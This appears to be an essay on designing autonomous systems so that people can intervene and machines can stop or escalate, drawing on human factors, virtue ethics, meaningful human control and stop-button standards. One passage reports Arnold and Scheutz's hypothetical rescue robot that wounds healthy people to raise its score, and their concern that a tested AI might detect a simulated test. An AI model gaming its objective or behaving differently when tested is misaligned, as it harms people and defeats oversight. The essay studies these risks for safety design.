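# Ethical reflexes in autonomous systems: designing for people to intervene and for machines to stop or ask

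## What an intervention consists of

Autonomous systems carry out tasks without a person directing each step. Some are physical machines, such as self-parking cars. Others are software, such as AI agents, which are usually built on language models and use tools to work through multi-step tasks with little supervision. When an autonomous system is about to do harm, a person has to interrupt it, or the system has to stop or refer the decision to someone. "Ethical reflex" here means a readiness, trained in a person or built into a machine, to stop, question or hand over a decision before harm is done. The phrase has no settled meaning, and most of the relevant research is published under the terms intervention, oversight and human factors (the study of how people work with machines).

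*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives the example of a driver who sees a group of preschoolers approaching while her car is parking itself. She stops the manoeuvre, waits until the children have passed, and lets the car resume.

Five things happen in that episode. The driver notices the children, which she would not do with her eyes on her phone. She interprets what she sees, recognising that they are heading for the parking space and the car is not slowing down. She decides that the car should stop and that she should be the one to stop it. She acts, say by pressing a button. Then the action takes effect, as the command reaches the car and the brakes stop it before a child gets there. An intervention is an action by a person that interrupts, corrects or takes over what an automated system is doing, and it prevents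 harm only if all five steps are complete before the harm occurs. A car moving at 5 km/h covers about 1.4 metres every second, whether that second is lost in interpreting or in braking.

The probabilities of completing each step also multiply. If a driver has a 90% chance (an invented figure) of completing each of the five steps once she has completed the ones before it, she stops the car about 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). Making any one step certain to succeed, for instance with a flawless button, raises that only to about 66%.

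In social psychology, Bibb Latané and John Darley developed a closely related model of how bystanders come to help in an emergency. A course text from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, lists its stages as noticing the event, interpreting it as an emergency, assuming responsibility, knowing the right form of help, and intervening. In the parking case, assuming responsibility doesn't need its own stage because the driver is plainly in charge, but it would be a real obstacle for five engineers watching the same dashboard. The bystander model ends with the helper's action, whereas an operator's action still has to take effect through a machine. *Bystander Intervention*, a guidance page from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, adds that people may not go through the stages in order; a driver, for example, can brake before working out what she saw.

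People can intervene without stopping the system. In Herrmann's example, the same driver realises that the car is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree. She could take the wheel for a while, or instruct the system to change direction further from the trunk. Herrmann sorts such interventions into six levels of mental effort. Stop-and-resume is at the bottom because it requires little more than watching and deciding once when to restart. The upper levels involve experimenting with the system's settings or foreseeing side effects across several automated processes. He derived the ordering from a theory of how people plan actions and did not test it on users, but it gives some reason to expect that stopping is the easiest intervention to turn into a routine.

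Whether an action has its intended effect depends partly on what the controls mean. In *Intervention User Interfaces*, Schmidt and Herrmann (2017) ask what it should mean when someone in a self-driving car takes a foot off the accelerator. It could be a request to slow down or a return to automatic speed control. A person who notices, interprets and decides correctly can still get the wrong result if the car is designed for the other meaning.

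### Reflex, habit and judgement

A bodily reflex is an unlearned response that needs no decision, such as pulling a hand off a hot plate before thinking about it. A habit is a learned response to a cue, such as braking when red lights come on ahead. Deliberate judgement means weighing the particular case, which takes time.

Reflex, habit and judgement help with different steps. A bodily reflex can speed up noticing, as when a loud bang makes a driver turn their head. It can also speed up movement, but only a fixed movement such as a flinch, which does not stop the car. A driver who habitually scans the path behind the car notices a familiar danger sooner, recognises it sooner, has a standing response to it and finds the button without looking. Judgement makes interpretation and decision more accurate, but it saves time only if it is done beforehand. A driver who has already decided to stop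 whenever anyone is near a moving car does not have to weigh the options when the children appear. The last step, taking effect, depends on brakes, software and connections, so the driver cannot make it faster.

Strictly speaking, an ethical reflex in a person is a habit that carries out a judgement made earlier. Like other habits, it can be triggered by the wrong cue, and it is not triggered when a problem occurs without the cue the person practised on.

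Whether an operator reacts by reflex or by thinking depends on how uncertain the environment is, as well as on practice, so the same operator may do the same work in different ways at different times. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge makes this point in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) when discussing the engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between skill-based behaviour (practised movement), rule-based behaviour (a known response to a known situation) and knowledge-based behaviour (reasoning from an understanding of the process). She suggests using "overlearned" responses, which people have rehearsed well beyond the point of getting them right, to give operators time to think. This requires frequent practice on a realistic simulator and enough understanding of the system's failures to be sure that the rehearsed responses cover every category of failure.

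People can also make a habit of the wrong response. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic mode and a slow, deliberate one. Routine decisions favour the fast mode, and people do not switch easily to the slow one in the middle of a task. Someone who approves an agent's requests all day may therefore learn to approve each request as soon as they see it.

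### Where a designer can put the readiness to stop

An ethical reflex can be built into the people around the machine, through training that makes intervening a habit. Operators decide faster when they know they have the authority to halt the process, because they need not wonder whether they will have to answer for it. To help people notice and act, Schmidt and Herrmann want an interface that unobtrusively keeps them aware of what the automation is doing, suggests ways to intervene and provides controls with immediate effect. People also need help interpreting what they notice. In the tree example, Herrmann thinks the driver should be able to tell whether the car's sensors cannot detect the soil around the trunk or the software misreads the sensor data.

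The other place is the machine itself. A machine that stops on its own goes through all five steps without a person, while one that asks does the noticing and leaves interpretation and decision to somebody who may not have been following the situation.

How fast a failure unfolds strongly affects whether shutdown can be manual or must be automatic. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, as in some nuclear reactors, Bainbridge holds that only a reliable automatic response will do, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argues, they should not build the plant. Manual shutdown is workable where the process can safely run unattended for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she would have the machine do it automatically. An aircraft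 in flight cannot simply be switched off, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it instead. A system's safe state is the condition it should reach when stopped, and standing still is only one example.

### The vocabulary of oversight

The operator is the person who watches an automated system and can intervene, on site or remotely. The driver beside the self-parking car is an operator, and so is a programmer supervising a coding agent, although the programmer is also the agent's user and wants the work finished.

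A human in the loop must approve before the system acts, as when an agent waits for permission to delete a file. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and may interrupt it, as the driver does. Mitchell and colleagues use "in the loop" more broadly, for almost any active participation, including feedback that developers later use for training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) keeps the narrower senses and adds a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. In its account, approval turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, people watching a system lose attention, and overall review discovers harm to individuals late.

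Escalation means passing a decision from a system to a person, or from one person to another with more authority. According to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, Amazon has reportedly required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted software changes.

Overreliance is accepting an automated system's actions or outputs more often than its accuracy warrants, as when a reviewer approves all hundred of an agent's changes although ten are faulty. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) contrasts it with disuse, the neglect of a helpful system, which false alarms often cause. A false alarm is a warning or escalation when nothing is wrong, such as a maintenance system's call to replace a healthy pump. Reducing one problem tends to worsen the other, since a system that asks more often will catch more trouble, but its operator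 will also learn that most requests are false alarms.

Automation bias covers two kinds of error that people make by trusting an aid. Drivers make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice and follow their navigation systems into rivers. A code reviewer who overlooks a flaw because the scanner did not flag it makes an error of omission.

Complacency is a failure to check automation that seems to be working, as when the driver answers messages while the car parks. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), link it to situations where other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Vigilance decrement is a decline in how well a person detects rare events the longer they watch, and it can occur without a competing task. For example, a guard whose only task is to watch a screen is more likely to miss an intruder in the second hour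 than in the first few minutes.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Better automation leaves these weaknesses in place, and Bainbridge argued that it makes several of them worse. She was writing about process plants, with examples from flight decks. A designer who regards people as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually to watch the automatic system and, when something goes wrong, to take over or call a more experienced colleague.

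Taking over requires skills that operators no longer practise once a process is automated. An experienced process operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators also tend to have to take over when the process is already going wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They learn a process properly only by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

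An operator in active control also has a mental picture of the plant's current state and what it will do next. Building that picture takes time. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must suddenly take over from automation doesn't have that time and acts on minimal information.

Monitoring an automatic system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites earlier vigilance research that found even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it can no longer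 be controlled, so Bainbridge wants automatic systems to fail obviously. If a plant installed a computer because it makes decisions better and faster than a person, the operator cannot check those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

Her argument therefore applies to every step the person performs. Operators notice problems late because their attention fades and faults are hidden. They have trouble interpreting what they notice because they lack a mental picture of the plant, and they decide and act less well because their knowledge has gone unused and their skills are rusty. She also describes one plant where the operators switched the process to manual on night shifts unless management was present. Her remedies include a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. Nobody can rehearse an unknown fault,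 so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies. The systems that fail least may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice in ordinary work.

Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's studies and reports no experiment of her own, and she acknowledges the argument's limits. Operators who face frequent alarms get plenty of experience in a normal day, so the irony applies most to systems that rarely need help. A later extension, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), objects to treating variation in human performance as a liability and argues that training, procedures and automation would rarely work without people's ability to adapt.

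Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, claiming that overseeing them wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They add a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. If developers treat a tired user's approvals as signs of success and train on them, the agent may come to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise, often as part of a plan that is already running. This difference is real, but it does not show how fast or how far an overseer's skills decline.

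### What different kinds of evidence can show

An ethical argument can establish what an operator owes to the people a machine endangers, but not whether training would help her intervene faster. Laws and engineering standards specify what a manufacturer must provide, which people may or may not use. A formal model is a mathematical description of a machine that chooses between acting, stopping and asking. It shows what follows from its assumptions, which an actual machine may not meet.

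Experiments on response time, overreliance and training can isolate a cause because the researcher changes one thing and holds the rest steady. But participants usually expect something to happen within the session, while a real operator may wait years. Observation of systems in use captures ordinary working behaviour, but it can be hard to interpret. If operators intervene less each month, the machine may have improved or they may have stopped looking. Approval records have a similar flaw. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) points out that a person's recorded acceptance does not by itself establish that what they accepted is correct.

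Accident reports can follow a single failure through all five steps in more detail than any experiment can. They don't show how often interventions fail, because there is seldom a report when a driver stops her car for some children and then lets it finish parking. The blame in these reports can also fall too readily on the person nearest the controls. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, quoted in The Straits Times, calls that person's position the "moral crumple zone" because the human takes the blame when the wider system malfunctions, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

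## The ethical argument for training people to intervene, and the objections

The ethical case for training operators to intervene comes mostly from virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person acting rather than on rules (deontology) or results (consequentialism). Gorichanaz (2022), in *Designing a Future Worth Wanting*, applies virtue ethics to interface design. He prefers it partly because nobody can write a complete list of rules for new technology or foresee all of its consequences. An operator faces both problems whenever a machine does something its manual doesn't cover.

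### How practice becomes character

Virtue ethicists hold that people become brave or honest by doing brave or honest things, more than by reading or thinking about them. Gorichanaz, drawing on the philosopher Shannon Vallor's book *Technology and the Virtues*, calls this moral habituation. The person has to understand why the action is right, so rote repetition is not enough, and over time she comes to take satisfaction in doing it. A trainee who repeatedly halts a machine because an instructor rings a bell learns to respond to the bell, but if she also knows that the machine cannot detect someone lying on the floor, she learns to look for people there.

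The systems people use affect what they practise. If a control console requires the operator to confirm and justify every stop, but requires nothing when she lets the machine run, she gets daily practice in letting it run. The console's designer has influenced her habits, intentionally or not. Gorichanaz notes that researchers have studied at length how people form habits with products, usually without asking whether the habits are morally good. He also objects to the view that virtue ethics in design concerns only the designer's own character, since a designer can build products that help users develop theirs.

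Vallor lists seven practices through which people acquire virtue, and two of them correspond closely to steps in an intervention. The first, moral attention, is the ability to notice what matters morally in a situation. Anyone would see the danger in her example of a coyote stalking a toddler, but most situations are less obvious, and people have to learn to read them. Gorichanaz wants designers to protect moral attention by avoiding technologies that completely consume their users' attention. The second, prudential judgement, is the ability to choose well among the available means, including when events are unexpected or move fast.

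His paper connects philosophy with existing research but reports no experiment, so it makes a designer's influence on character plausible without showing how large it is. Trials are needed to test whether moral exercises change what people do.

Since the 1960s, some psychologists have doubted that people have stable virtues. On their view, called situationism, whether people lie or tell the truth depends on the pressures of the moment rather than on how honest they are. Gorichanaz replies that the best-known experiments behind this view, by Stanley Milgram and Philip Zimbardo, now look dubious, and that newer studies that follow people over longer periods find stable traits. If the situationists were right, training operators' character would do little good. Designers would matter even more, though, because the console, the length of the shift and the manager's reaction to stoppages make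 up much of an operator's situation.

### Judgement about opaque machines

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) extends the argument to systems whose users, and often developers, cannot see how an input leads to an output. Its examples are mainly military. Suppose such a system flags an unarmed man as a threat. A guard who reviews the video sees that he has no weapon and corrects the mistake. If the same software controls a weapon that selects and fires at targets itself, beyond the range of the operator's connection, nobody can correct the mistake.

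Wood and Rebera believe that a trained person contributes something here that another layer of software cannot. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss that he is bathing, a detail that might make a person hesitate even if they weren't looking for it. Wood and Rebera think no rulebook could capture this sensitivity, because engineers would probably have programmed it in already if it could be written down. This argument is weak because, as they explain themselves, machine-learning systems pick up many patterns that nobody wrote down. To justify training people, it is enough to show that the machine now in use lacks this sensitivity.

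Operators can also apply their judgement to the machine itself. Wood and Rebera compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who can tell from small cues what the animal is about to do. The operator learns to recognise when a system is close to the limit of its abilities, even if she couldn't explain how it works. She can only learn this if the system behaves consistently for long enough, but developers may replace a model within weeks.

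Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a resource that fatigue, overload and distress use up. Experienced people use less of it to make the same decision. They conclude that a commander should delegate to an opaque system only when she expects to run out of judgement otherwise. For instance, a commander who can direct the defence against current threats, but not against a second front as well, might let an automatic system intercept incoming missiles.

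Wood and Rebera answer the objection that delegation erodes skill by arguing that someone who delegates correctly should finish the day with almost no judgement left. They imagine a meter that runs from 100 down to 0, and if she doesn't end the day near 0, she delegated too much. This would keep people in practice, but it would also leave them with almost nothing in reserve for an emergency in the last hour of a shift. Wood and Rebera don't measure how judgement runs down, and they concede that they have no sure way to protect a skill that is always the first to be handed to the machine.

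### Meaningful human control

An operator with excellent judgement still needs control over the machine, and being present does not guarantee it. Wood and Rebera point out that no human is fast enough to intervene in high-frequency trading. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments used it to demand that people, rather than computers, remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them.

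Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, base their account on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

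Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on them. Suppose a commander would call off an attack if there were children at the target. Her system meets the condition if it would report children when they were there, would not report them when they weren't, and would change its behaviour accordingly. A good record is not enough, because the system may be responding to the wrong feature. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background, and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A self-parking car that has stopped for every child so far might likewise be responding to brightly coloured coats.

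Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. If the programmers know the system's limits but consider its use the commander's responsibility, and the commander accepts that responsibility without knowing the limits, nobody meets the condition.

People can also be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink knowing she would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that operators have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that its designers have a duty to make that check feasible. A pilot who neglects to check, and then cannot override an automatic manoeuvre that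 causes a collision, may be to blame for not checking. If he did check, but a design or maintenance fault deprived him of control, the engineers or inspectors he relied on may be responsible.

Neither condition requires an operator at the controls, because a system can track the reasons of its designers or of legislators instead. The account therefore supports training operators only where the design leaves them something to do. Meaningful control also doesn't ensure good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it. But they do want people along the chain able and motivated to prevent harm, and they doubt that commanders without enough training and experience would feel that a machine's actions were their own. On this point their account matches the argument from habituation.

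Engineers cannot build a machine from these conditions alone, so Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties that are more practical. They developed these properties through structured discussion among engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, and illustrate them with an automated car and a system that scores job applicants' video interviews.

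- The system has explicit limits on where it may operate, moral as well as technical. A person can use a hammer as a weapon but ought not to, and designers should draw the same distinction for an AI system.
- People and software have compatible pictures of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is in charge. If the driver and the car each treat the other as being in control, nobody is steering.
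- People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
- Explicit links, such as logs of design and policy decisions, connect what the system does to people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The property concerning ability and authority bears most directly on operators. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier work by Flemisch and others, that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority, and her authority should not exceed her ability:

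responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody has units for these quantities, but their ordering is enough to identify bad designs. The driver in the car scenario may take her hands off the wheel, but must stay alert and take over when the car alerts her. She has the authority to take control at any time. If she has lost track of the traffic, or the car alerts her only at the last second, her ability falls short of her authority and she cannot fairly bear full responsibility. The same is true of a hiring manager who has the final say but approves the software's recommendations without assessing the candidates, even though he has plenty of time to do so. Training could raise the manager's ability, and the driver's too if the car warned her earlier.

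### Operators with and without a real chance to act

An operator whose responsibility exceeds their ability is in the moral crumple zone and may take the blame for the whole system's failure. Elish (2019) developed the idea in *Moral Crumple Zones* by analysing several high-profile accidents and their media coverage. The journalist John Naughton's blog, Memex, gives the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the safety driver in an Uber test car as examples. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains in its account of Elish's work that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas the moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

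Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that a person's oversight is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. We can use these conditions to decide whether an operator had a real chance to intervene. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes causal power as the ability to influence the system in ways relevant to one's goals, self-control as the ability to act autonomously and stay attentive, and fitting intentions as wanting the oversight to be effective. Epistemic access is, roughly, knowing enough about the system and the situation to judge what to do. All four conditions are necessary, so strength in one cannot make up for the absence of another.

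In a hypothetical example, Ana and Tom supervise delivery robots on pavements in different cities, from separate control rooms. In each city, a robot is heading towards a man who has fallen and is lying five metres ahead. Ana sees him and knows that the robots don't recognise people lying down. She is watching only two robots and has just had a break. She wants to prevent an injury, and her stop command takes effect almost at once. She meets all four conditions, and the robot stops well short of the man.

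Tom has the same view, knowledge, alertness and good will, and he presses the button just as quickly, but his company's network delays each command by four seconds. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot would cover six metres in that time, so it hits the man. Tom lacked causal power, and training could not have given it to him. If the incident report records only that a supervisor was on duty and failed to prevent the collision, he is in the crumple zone.

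Training might have helped if Tom had failed one of the other conditions. An instructor can teach him what the robots overlook, and practice can make it easier to keep scanning the screens if there are not too many. His intentions are harder to influence, especially if the company pays him per delivery. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but suggests that satisfying work could make the right intentions more likely.

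### Whether a reflex can be a moral act

A sceptic may say that an operator who stops a machine by reflex is not exercising moral judgement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give this objection some support. One of their examples of inadequate control, taken from Horowitz and Scharre, is a person whose task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". Such a person has too little information or too few options to control anything that matters.

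Fischer and Ravizza's theory supports the same conclusion, because it excuses people whose actions don't respond to strong reasons. One example is an agoraphobic who recognises that he should go outside to help someone but cannot bring himself to do it. An operator would resemble him if she could not help pressing stop whenever a warning light flashed, even when she could see that this would strand a bus on a level crossing.

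Virtue ethicists can reply that the habit they have in mind is not rote, because a trained response may carry out a judgement the operator made earlier. The idea of tracing helps explain why the response is still hers. If blame for a crash can be traced to the driver's decision to drink, credit for a timely stop can be traced to the training in which the operator understood why she should stop and agreed to do so. Wood and Rebera add that a virtuous person mostly sees what to do and does it, and deliberates step by step only in unclear cases.

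This makes a reflex morally respectable, but the reflex can still be wrong. Aviation shows how training can allow for that. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the policy for collision avoidance systems, which steer aircraft away from each other. In a split-second emergency, pilots defer to the system by default, but they may overrule it in certain cases, such as when the other aircraft's pilot is obviously overriding his own system. The right trained response is usually to leave the machine alone, but pilots also have to learn the exceptions.

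Wood and Rebera also want institutional rules to check intuition, so that a commander whose snap judgement departs far from the rules has a reason to reconsider. This check suits decisions to launch a system better than decisions to halt one, because an operator with two seconds left has no time to reconsider. Relying on her reflex is easiest to defend where an unnecessary stop does little harm.

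### Oversight as cover for a bad system

Ben Green raises a more political objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are largely unable to perform the oversight these policies require, so the policies legitimise faulty algorithms by creating a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm. Training could make this worse, because a company that has trained its operators to intervene can point to the training after an accident, and an operator who failed to intervene looks more culpable for having had it.

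Green proposes shifting the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works.

Defenders of human control can accept much of this. The rule that responsibility must not exceed authority or ability already forbids blaming Tom. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people legally responsible when they lack the relevant knowledge, capacity and opportunity may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want people to be able to judge an AI system unacceptable in some contexts, and Wood and Rebera's default is not to use an opaque one. Sterz and colleagues' conditions could serve as a test before deployment, and a company whose operators cannot meet them would have to change or abandon the system.

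But anyone who makes these replies concedes Green's main point. The replies make training defensible where someone has shown that the operators can control the system, and the theories don't require a company to show this. Tom's employer could adopt the vocabulary of meaningful control, train him thoroughly and still never measure the delay on its network.

### Whether the stop button comes too late

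Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *The “big red button” is too late*, criticize proposals for emergency buttons that an AI system cannot learn to evade or disable. They grant for the sake of argument that such a button would work, but object that its designers don't explain how anyone would know when to press it. If the operator waits until the system misbehaves, some of the damage is already done. To press it earlier, she needs a way to predict misbehavior and some idea of how much risk justifies a shutdown.

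A system may do harm without any obvious moment for a person to intervene. Arnold and Scheutz recall the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers had cars detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. This did real harm, but no bystander would have reached for a stop button at any point. A learning system may also have acquired prejudices or bad strategies long before anyone notices, and halting it does not remove them.

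They would rather have engineers build explicit ethical principles into a system and verify how it will behave. For systems whose workings nobody can inspect, they propose an "ethical core", a layer of software beneath the AI system, which the system cannot detect or alter. From time to time, while the system keeps working, the core copies it and tests the copy in a simulated world, using an ethically difficult situation with a known correct response. If the copy fails, the core takes over the original, brings it into an orderly state and shuts it down.

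One of their examples is a rescue robot that has to report the locations of as many wounded people as possible. It learns that it can improve its score by wounding healthy people and reporting them. A supervisor with a stop button would discover this strategy when the robot attacked someone, whereas the ethical core would probably detect it in simulation.

Arnold and Scheutz's proposal is a sketch, and they acknowledge its limits. The simulation has to be realistic enough that the copy can't detect the test, and the scenarios have to resemble those the robot will meet. Passing does not guarantee good behaviour. They also have no method yet for judging harm that develops slowly, such as when a way of distributing resources seems fair on a small scale but leads to severe shortages over the years.

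These limits are also reasons to keep a trained person nearby. Arnold and Scheutz regard the red button as one form of back-up and object only to relying on it alone. Earlier testing should reduce how often someone has to press it. The remaining cases will tend to be ones that no scenario covered, so the rescue robot's supervisor would have to recognise an attack she had never rehearsed.

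## Stop controls and the rules that require them

Even when an operator presses a stop button in time, the result depends on how engineers wired it. IEC 60204-1, the main international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power to the motors immediately. Category 1 brakes the machine under power, then cuts the power once it has stopped. Category 2 also brakes the machine under power but leaves the power on afterwards.

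Suppose a robot arm is swinging an engine block across a workshop. If the power is cut mid-swing, the motors can't slow the arm, so it depends on its mechanical brakes. A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the arm to rest along a controlled path before cutting the power. After a category 2 stop, the motors stay powered and hold the block in the air. Work can resume within a second, but a controller fault could also set the arm moving while somebody is standing under it.

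ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1, and the manufacturer must work out which is less dangerous for its machine. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, quotes two of the standard's central requirements. The stop must be "initiated by a single human action", and it "shall override all other functions". The button is red on a yellow background and stays down once pressed. Releasing it must not restart the machine, which takes a separate action. Under the standard, an emergency stop must add to guards and other protection, not replace them.

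These rules reduce what the operator has to do to intervene. She doesn't have to remember a code or choose settings, and she knows what the button will do. The standard applies to machinery, but it is a useful comparison for software. An agent's stop control takes at least three actions if it requires a login, a menu and a confirmation box.

### Stops that work when nobody acts

An operator who has fainted cannot press a stop button. Dead-man devices on trains therefore require the driver to keep holding down a handle or pedal, and the brakes come on when she lets go. The device can still fail, because a driver who collapses may keep the pedal down with her weight, or she can wedge it if she finds holding it tiresome.

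Vigilance devices also require the driver to act at intervals. On German trains, for example, the driver must briefly release the pedal at least every 30 seconds or so. Otherwise a lamp lights, a buzzer sounds a few seconds later, and then the train brakes. This catches a driver who has collapsed on the pedal. It is less likely to catch one who is daydreaming, because releasing a pedal twice a minute easily becomes a habit that needs no attention to the track.

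Automated cars combine a check on the driver with a request for help and an automatic stop. UN Regulation 157 sets the conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed on motorways while the driver does something else. The first version, adopted in 2020, limited them to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

Such a system has to monitor whether the driver could take over. It checks that she is in her seat with the belt fastened, and it looks for signs that she is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If the system has not detected at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, the car must warn her immediately. If the warning goes on for 15 seconds, the car must ask her to take over.

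The regulation calls this request a transition demand. The car must also issue one when the system reaches its limits, such as when the motorway is about to end or a sensor has failed. Within four seconds, the demand must become more insistent and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre. This may not start until ten seconds after the demand, unless the car or the system has a severe fault. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally in its own lane and braking no harder than 4 m/s². It must not move off again without input from the driver.

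At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in those ten seconds and needs about another 160 to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². If the driver is asleep, the car stops at least 19 seconds and half a kilometre after the demand began. It may be standing in a motorway lane, which is dangerous, though less so than driving on with nobody in control.

When a driver has to watch the road the whole time, monitoring is meant to keep her watching. Perez describes the American recall of about two million Teslas over Autosteer, a steering assistant. The cars stayed in use, and the recall was a software update that added driver-monitoring alerts and restrictions.

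### Stopping for good and stopping for a while

Herrmann argues that people avoid the emergency stop button because somebody has to restart the machine afterwards. If pressing it means an expensive interruption and a slow restart, they tend to let the process run or find a workaround, an unplanned and sometimes forbidden way of getting the job done without touching the machine.

Herrmann's example is a lorry's brake assistant, which is meant to prevent rear-end collisions. When a car joins the motorway just in front, the assistant may brake even though the driver has the situation under control. Some drivers switch it off near slip roads and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes an intervention button that suspends the assistant for a preset time and signals when it is active again. An intervention, as he defines it, is always temporary. The system keeps running in the background,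 ready to resume, so the user has an option between shutting it down completely and leaving it alone.

Herrmann orders his six levels of intervention by how much planning they require. The levels cover both continuous control and separate decisions.

| Level | What the person does | During continuous control | With separate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts or rejects, then lets the system resume | Suspends an alarm system briefly | Delays one order until a storm has passed |
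| 2 | Takes over, or corrects one result | Drives past a construction site herself | Enters the special needs of an emergency into a warehouse system |
| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for the moment | Lowers the car's speed in a scenic landscape | Takes certain goods off the priority list |
| 4 | Makes such a change to see what happens | Raises an alarm threshold to test whether the alarm was needed | Has a route planner avoid one road to compare travel times |
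| 5 | Makes a change that applies for a period ahead | Reduces watering for several days | Delays a type of order until a supplier updates its warranties |
| 6 | Changes connected processes and allows for side effects | Postpones several household appliances until the sun is out | Holds back an order that other deliveries depend on |

People can respond to a single warning at several of these levels. When software predicts that a pump is about to fail, the plant operator can reject the warning and keep a spare pump ready. She can also raise the software's threshold for pressure fluctuation, or check old cases to see whether the new threshold would still have caught the real failures. Someone with two seconds to prevent an injury can use only the first level, or the second if she already has her hands on the controls.

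Herrmann also wants the system to record interventions. If lorry drivers press the button at every slip road, somebody should change the assistant's settings permanently so that they no longer need to press it.

He cites no measurements of how often people hold back from an emergency stop because of its consequences, so his reason is plausible but unproven. His remedy also conflicts with ISO 13850 on one point. He allows a system to resume by itself after a set time, whereas the standard forbids a machine to restart just because somebody has released the button. Both rules suit their own examples, because a suspended system should restart by itself only if it is less dangerous on than off. A timer should switch a lorry's brake assistant back on, but not a metal press, which may have a hand in it. The self-parking car that has stopped for a group of children should also wait for the driver,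 because a timer could run out while one child is still behind it.

### Who may stop what, and on what evidence

So far the person who sees the danger has also been able to end it. Perez is interested in what happens when those are different people. He asks four questions about any stop:

- What can people stop, how quickly, and with what harm from the stop itself?
- Who may stop it?
- What evidence is enough to justify stopping it?
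- Whose knowledge counts when people decide this?

He then compares four cases. The simplest is the escalator, where anybody may press the stop button and no expertise is needed to see that a passenger's scarf has caught in the steps. Bystanders may still fail to press it, as riders did before a man's death at a Massachusetts station in 2026, or may press it for fun and make people fall. Washington's transit authority feared pranksters and did not order prominent signs for its buttons until an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. London's railway byelaws instead let everyone use the button and impose fines for misuse.

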